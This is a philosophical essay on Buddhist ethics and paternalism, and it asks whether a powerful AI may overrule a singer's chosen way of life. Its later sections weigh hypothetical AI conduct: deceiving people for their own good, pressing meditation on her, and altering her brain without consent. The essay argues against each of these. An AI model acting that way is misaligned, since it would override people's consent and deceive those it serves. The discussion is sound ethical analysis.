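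Most people would let the captain kill the thief to save five hundred others. The story is unusual because he also does it for the thief's sake. Asaṅga, an influential Mahāyāna philosopher, describes a similar case and concludes that the killer is blameless and gains great merit. He also thinks a bodhisattva does wrong by holding back from harsh action that would benefit others. Candrakīrti compares such acts to a doctor cutting off a finger to stop a snake's poison from spreading.

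Scholars disagree about whether the captain suffers for the killing. He is eventually reborn as the Buddha, who steps on a thorn in his last life. Peter Harvey takes this as a bad effect of the killing, which would make the killing a necessary evil. Jenkins replies that the sutra rules this out, because the Buddha says he let the thorn pierce him only to teach people about karma. Theravāda commentators hold that nobody can kill out of compassion.

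Jenkins also shows how far Buddhists could take this kind of reasoning. According to the *Mahāparinirvāṇa Sūtra*, a person with a pure motive can, without karmic penalty, kill someone who persecutes Buddhists or mocks the Mahāyāna. In a Sri Lankan chronicle, eight arhats console King Duṭṭhagāmaṇi after a war in which he has killed millions. They tell him that his victims count as one and a half people, since only two had made any commitment to Buddhism and the rest were no better than animals.

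A storyteller can guarantee that the captain knows what the thief intends, has no other way to stop him and feels nothing but compassion. A real ruler who believes he meets the same conditions may be as badly mistaken as Duṭṭhagāmaṇi's advisers. The story is also a poor precedent for overruling the singer, because the singer is not about to hurt anyone.

### Waiting to be asked

The Buddha is much more reserved in the early discourses. In Thanissaro's translation of the *Ayacana Sutta*, he has just attained awakening and is inclined not to teach, because he thinks people delight in attachment and will not understand him. The god Brahmā begs him to reconsider, saying that some beings have "little dust in their eyes". The Buddha surveys the world and sees that people differ, like lotuses in a pond, some still under water and others risen above it. He agrees to teach and declares the doors open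 "to those with ears".

The Buddha teaches after a god asks him to, and he offers his teaching to people who are willing to listen. This isn't quite respect for their choices, because the request doesn't come from his future pupils, and he hesitates because teaching people who could not understand would be tiresome.

The *Kālāma Sutta* gives individuals a larger role. The Kālāmas, whose town many teachers visit, complain that each one praises his own doctrine and attacks the others. The Buddha says they are right to be in doubt. He advises them not to rely on tradition, scripture, logical conjecture or the thought that "this contemplative is our teacher". Instead they should go by what they know for themselves to be harmful or beneficial, the advice that Baker cites against strong pessimism. When he asks whether greed, aversion and delusion do people good or harm, the Kālāmas answer that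 they do harm.

Modern readers often treat the Buddha's advice to the Kālāmas as permission to believe whatever seems right to them. Thanissaro, in *Kalama Sutta*, points out that the Buddha also tells the Kālāmas to consider what wise people criticize and praise, so their own preferences are not a sufficient guide. Bodhi, in *A Look at the Kalama Sutta*, adds that the Kālāmas were not yet disciples, and that the Buddha expected more trust from people who were. Bodhi thinks the advice could be dangerous for anyone with an undeveloped moral sense.

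Both are right that the Buddha does not make preferences the measure of the good. A greedy man who likes being greedy is still harming himself. But the Buddha asks the Kālāmas questions and lets them reach this conclusion themselves. He treats their judgement as evidence, at least when they consider the effects of greed calmly, which weakens the second premise of the argument for overruling people. If townspeople with no training can recognize what harms them, their teachers have less reason to decide for them.

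The Buddha could still be blunt. Jenkins describes a discourse in which Prince Abhaya asks the Buddha whether he ever says things people do not want to hear. The prince has a baby on his lap, and the Buddha asks what he would do if the child put a pebble in its mouth. Abhaya says he would take it out even if he drew blood. Although this example involves force, the Buddha uses it to explain his harsh words, which he speaks only when they are true, beneficial and timely.

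### Could anyone impose awakening?

A simpler reason not to overrule people may be that it would not work. The *Dhammapada*, a collection of verses attributed to the Buddha, says "You yourselves must strive; the Buddhas only point the way" (*Maggavagga*, translated by Buddharakkhita). An earlier verse says that "no one can purify another" (Access to Insight).

The Buddha explains why in *To Gaṇaka Moggallāna*. Moggallāna, an accountant, asks whether all the Buddha's disciples attain nirvana. The Buddha says that some do and some don't. Moggallāna finds this odd, since nirvana exists, the path exists and the Buddha is there to guide them. The Buddha asks him why, when he gives two travellers the same directions to the city of Rājagaha, one might arrive while the other takes a wrong road. Moggallāna replies, "What can I do about that?" and says that he only shows the way. The Buddha says the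 same of himself.

The comparison doesn't prove that awakening cannot be imposed. Moggallāna could have tied the lost traveller to a cart and driven him to Rājagaha. To rule out anything similar, a Buddhist needs a further argument:

1. Awakening consists in seeing for oneself that there is no self.
2. Nobody can see something for someone else.
3. Therefore nobody can awaken someone else.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. A surgeon cannot see a sunset for a blind woman, but he can operate on her eyes so that she can see it herself. The Buddha compared gaining insight to having a doctor restore one's sight. The training he describes to Moggallāna includes moral conduct, guarding the senses, eating moderately, staying alert and meditating in seclusion. On the Buddhist view, these practices change the mind by changing its causes. If a machine could produce the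 same changes in the brain directly, it is hard to see why the resulting insight would not be real.

The machine could much more easily produce something that only looked like awakening. Cummiskey (2020), in *Ego-less Agency*, discusses the philosopher John Martin Fischer's point that hypnosis, brainwashing or electronic stimulation could bring a person's desires into line with her values. Fischer denies that this is enough for free agency, because a free person must also respond to reasons. Cummiskey applies this to Buddhism and argues that meditators need wisdom and morality as well as control over their minds. If a singer lost her ambition after brain stimulation and could explain the change only by repeating that there is no self, she would be calm but would lack the wisdom Cummiskey has in mind.

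An AI might find it hard to tell the difference. It could check her answers, her brain activity and her behaviour, but Buddhists disagree about what awakening is like. So the third premise of the argument for overruling people is very uncertain, but it could be true. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong to awaken the singer by force, even if the method worked, has to say that she has a right to refuse.

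### Are there rights in Buddhism?

In *Are There "Human Rights" in Buddhism?* (1995), Keown asks whether Buddhists have any basis for human rights. He defines a right as a benefit that gives its holder either a claim on other people or freedom from some demand they might make. Neither Sanskrit nor Pali has a word for this, but Keown argues that people can have a concept without a word for it. Buddhists believe that husbands and wives, teachers and pupils, and kings and subjects have duties to each other under the Dharma, the moral order that the Buddha taught. If a king has a duty to judge his subjects impartially, they are entitled to impartial judgement. Keown concludes that rights exist in classical Buddhism "in embryonic form". He also suggests that the doctrine of no-self could support them, because it makes everyone equal in the deepest sense.

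Adam (2013) says in *Buddhism, Equality, Rights* that Keown's article set the terms of the debate. The collection *Buddhism and human rights* includes several replies. In "Why there are no rights in Buddhism", Craig Ihara denies that every duty creates a right. For example, ballet dancers have duties to one another, but a dancer who misses his cue spoils the performance without violating anybody's rights. Peter Junger thought that Buddhists value most of the interests that human rights protect but may have little use for the label, which comes from European history. Jay Garfield treats compassion as the foundation of morality and rights as a way of securing what compassion requires.

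Even if Keown is right, the rights he finds may not protect the singer. His examples are mostly claims to good treatment, such as a wife's claim to her husband's support. The singer needs a liberty to turn down something that would be good for her. A king's duty to treat his subjects well does not obviously give them that liberty, and a compassionate king might think this duty required him to ignore their objections. Equality doesn't help much either, since a ruler could overrule everyone equally.

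Buddhists can accept such a right without finding it in their scriptures. Love of All Wisdom's *Rights are instrumental* (2016) describes how the philosopher Jacques Maritain, defending the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, thought that people could agree on a list of rights as a political means while disagreeing about why the things it protects are good. A Buddhist could defend the singer's right to refuse because it keeps rulers from forcing their views on monks and nuns, as the Chinese government has done in Tibet. Keown's later essay *Are Human Rights Compatible with Buddhism?* gives a "generally affirmative answer" and notes that few Buddhists today would reject human rights outright.

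### Gross National Happiness

Bhutan's government has adopted a partly Buddhist view of the good. In the 1970s its king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, said that gross national happiness mattered more than gross national product. The 2008 constitution requires the state to promote conditions in which people can pursue gross national happiness.

The government measures progress with an index covering nine equally weighted domains: psychological well-being, health, education, time use, cultural diversity and resilience, good governance, community vitality, ecological diversity and resilience, and living standards. The domains contain 33 indicators, some of them clearly Buddhist. Survey respondents report how often they meditate and whether they consider karma in their daily lives. Compassion, generosity and calm count as positive emotions, and selfishness and jealousy as negative ones.

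Each indicator has a sufficiency threshold, and anything above it adds nothing to the score. A family with enough income does not raise the index by doubling it. This fits Payutto's view that the desire for well-being has a limit and craving has none. The index counts a person as happy if she reaches the threshold in at least 66% of the indicators, by weight. The formula is

GNH = H + (1 − H) × S,

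where H is the share of people who are happy and S is the average share of indicators in which everyone else has enough. In the 2022 survey of about 11,000 people, H was 48.1% and S about 57.8%, giving an index of 0.781. It had been 0.743 in 2010 and 0.756 in 2015.

The survey asks about meditation but does not require it, so the index can guide policy without overruling anyone. However, it gives less weight to what people want than to what its designers think they need. A Bhutanese lawyer who never prays, works long hours and loves her life could fall below the threshold, while a less contented farmer passes it.

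Bhutan's treatment of its Nepali-speaking minority, the Lhotshampas, is far more troubling. During a census in the south in the late 1980s, the government required them to prove they had lived in Bhutan in 1958. It also made the national dress and code of etiquette, *driglam namzha*, compulsory in public and stopped teaching Nepali in schools. Protests followed in 1990, and the authorities responded with arrests and expulsions. Around 100,000 people ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. Most later resettled in other countries, mainly the United States. The government said many of them were illegal immigrants or had left voluntarily. Refugees said officials had forced them to sign forms agreeing to leave.

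Critics link these events to Gross National Happiness because its official aims include preserving Bhutan's culture, which was also the government's stated reason for its policies in the south. Defenders reply that the expulsions came from disputes over citizenship and from fear after neighbouring Sikkim, a Buddhist kingdom with a Nepali-speaking majority, became part of India in 1975. They add that the Gross National Happiness index was created almost two decades after the expulsions.

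The defenders are probably right that the pursuit of happiness did not cause the expulsions. Governments with no interest in happiness have expelled minorities for similar reasons. But the critics are right that a government that decides which culture is good for its people can come to treat those who live differently as a threat. The index still includes people's attitudes to *driglam namzha* as an indicator of well-being. It covers only people living in Bhutan, so the misery of those forced out does not lower the score.

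### What could a powerful AI do for the singer?

An AI that accepted the Buddhist view could begin by offering to teach the singer to meditate. This fits the Buddha's practice of teaching those who would listen, and it respects her right to refuse. But she must be able to ignore the offer. If the system that manages her bookings and answers her messages suggested meditation every morning, she might agree just to stop the suggestions.

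It could also try to persuade her. The standard that the Buddha gave Prince Abhaya would let it tell her unwelcome truths, such as that each of her last three hits pleased her for only a month. By the standard he gave the Kālāmas, it should let her check this against her own experience and not ask her to believe it on the machine's authority. The father in the parable of the burning house lied because his children had minutes to live and could not understand the danger. The singer has years and can follow an argument, so the parable does not justify telling her, for example, that meditation will make her more famous. A machine that deceived millions of people for their own good would also lose their trust, and they might then ignore its warnings about real dangers.

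With her consent, the AI might alter her brain. Baker argues that Buddhists should in principle support using biomedical technology to improve people's lives, provided it has no harmful side effects. Buddhists do not believe in a sacred human essence that technology might violate, and they are practical about ending dukkha. He thinks they should welcome brain stimulation during meditation if it helps people see more quickly that there is no self.

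This seems right for Baker's example, in which people are already meditating and want the insight. But suppose the singer asks for a treatment for stage fright, and it also removes her wish to perform. She did not consent to that, even if the AI thinks she is better off. Nobody can fully understand awakening in advance, so perfectly informed consent is impossible, but the same is true of having a child. The AI could tell her what earlier patients had gained and lost, start with small, reversible changes, and ask for her consent again after each one.

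Altering her brain without her consent is different. Baker's argument is about whether the result would be valuable and does not show that anyone may force it on her. The captain's story comes closest to a justification, but he kills only because he has no other way to prevent a terrible crime. A powerful AI would nearly always have another way, such as locking the thief in his cabin, warning the next port and protecting the merchants, without altering anyone's mind. The more it could do, the less often it would need such a last resort. Parfit would let others prevent someone from doing great harm to her later self, but even that would justify only stopping a particular act, such as signing a ruinous contract, not giving her a new character.

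### The liberal reply

Liberals have a reason to leave the singer alone that does not depend on her being right about her own good. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that thoughtful people who are free to discuss religion and morality will go on disagreeing, because the evidence is complex and they weigh it in the light of different lives. The reply to the Buddhist can be put like this:

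1. Reasonable people disagree deeply about what makes a life good, and will continue to do so.
2. Those with power should not force people to live by a view that they can reasonably reject.
3. People can reasonably reject the Buddhist view of the good, as they can its rivals.
4. Therefore nobody should force the singer to live by it.

On this argument, individual choice matters more because preferences fail as a measure of the good. If everyone agreed that satisfying preferences was good, an AI could in theory work out what people preferred and provide it. Since they don't agree, someone has to decide which view of the good each person will live by, and liberals hold that each person should decide for herself.

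A Buddhist can accept most of this. Buddhists disagree among themselves, so an AI that imposed "the Buddhist good" would overrule many of them too. A Buddhist also has her own reasons to be wary of power, since a ruler who forces others to be selfless may be acting from a craving to control them. If a Buddhist doubts that she is awakened, she also has to allow that craving and delusion may distort her judgement of other people's lives.

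A Buddhist cannot accept that leaving people alone is always neutral. If a singer's record company pays for an AI that studies her moods and feeds her envy to keep her working, she is not choosing her way of life free from interference. A Buddhist and a liberal could both support laws against such systems, because the company is manipulating the singer whether or not ambition is good for her. They would disagree about banning an honest advertisement for fame.

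The liberal reply is least convincing to a Buddhist who is certain that the singer's ambition will lead to countless painful lives. If that is true, respecting her choice allows enormous suffering, and reasonable disagreement may look like a poor excuse for not intervening. But a Christian who is equally certain that only faith in Christ can save her from hell could make the same argument, and so could an AI that had reached some third conclusion. None of them can give her evidence that she could not reasonably doubt. Until one of them can, the Buddhist has the same reason as everyone else to want a rule that prevents the most powerful believer from overruling other people's choices.
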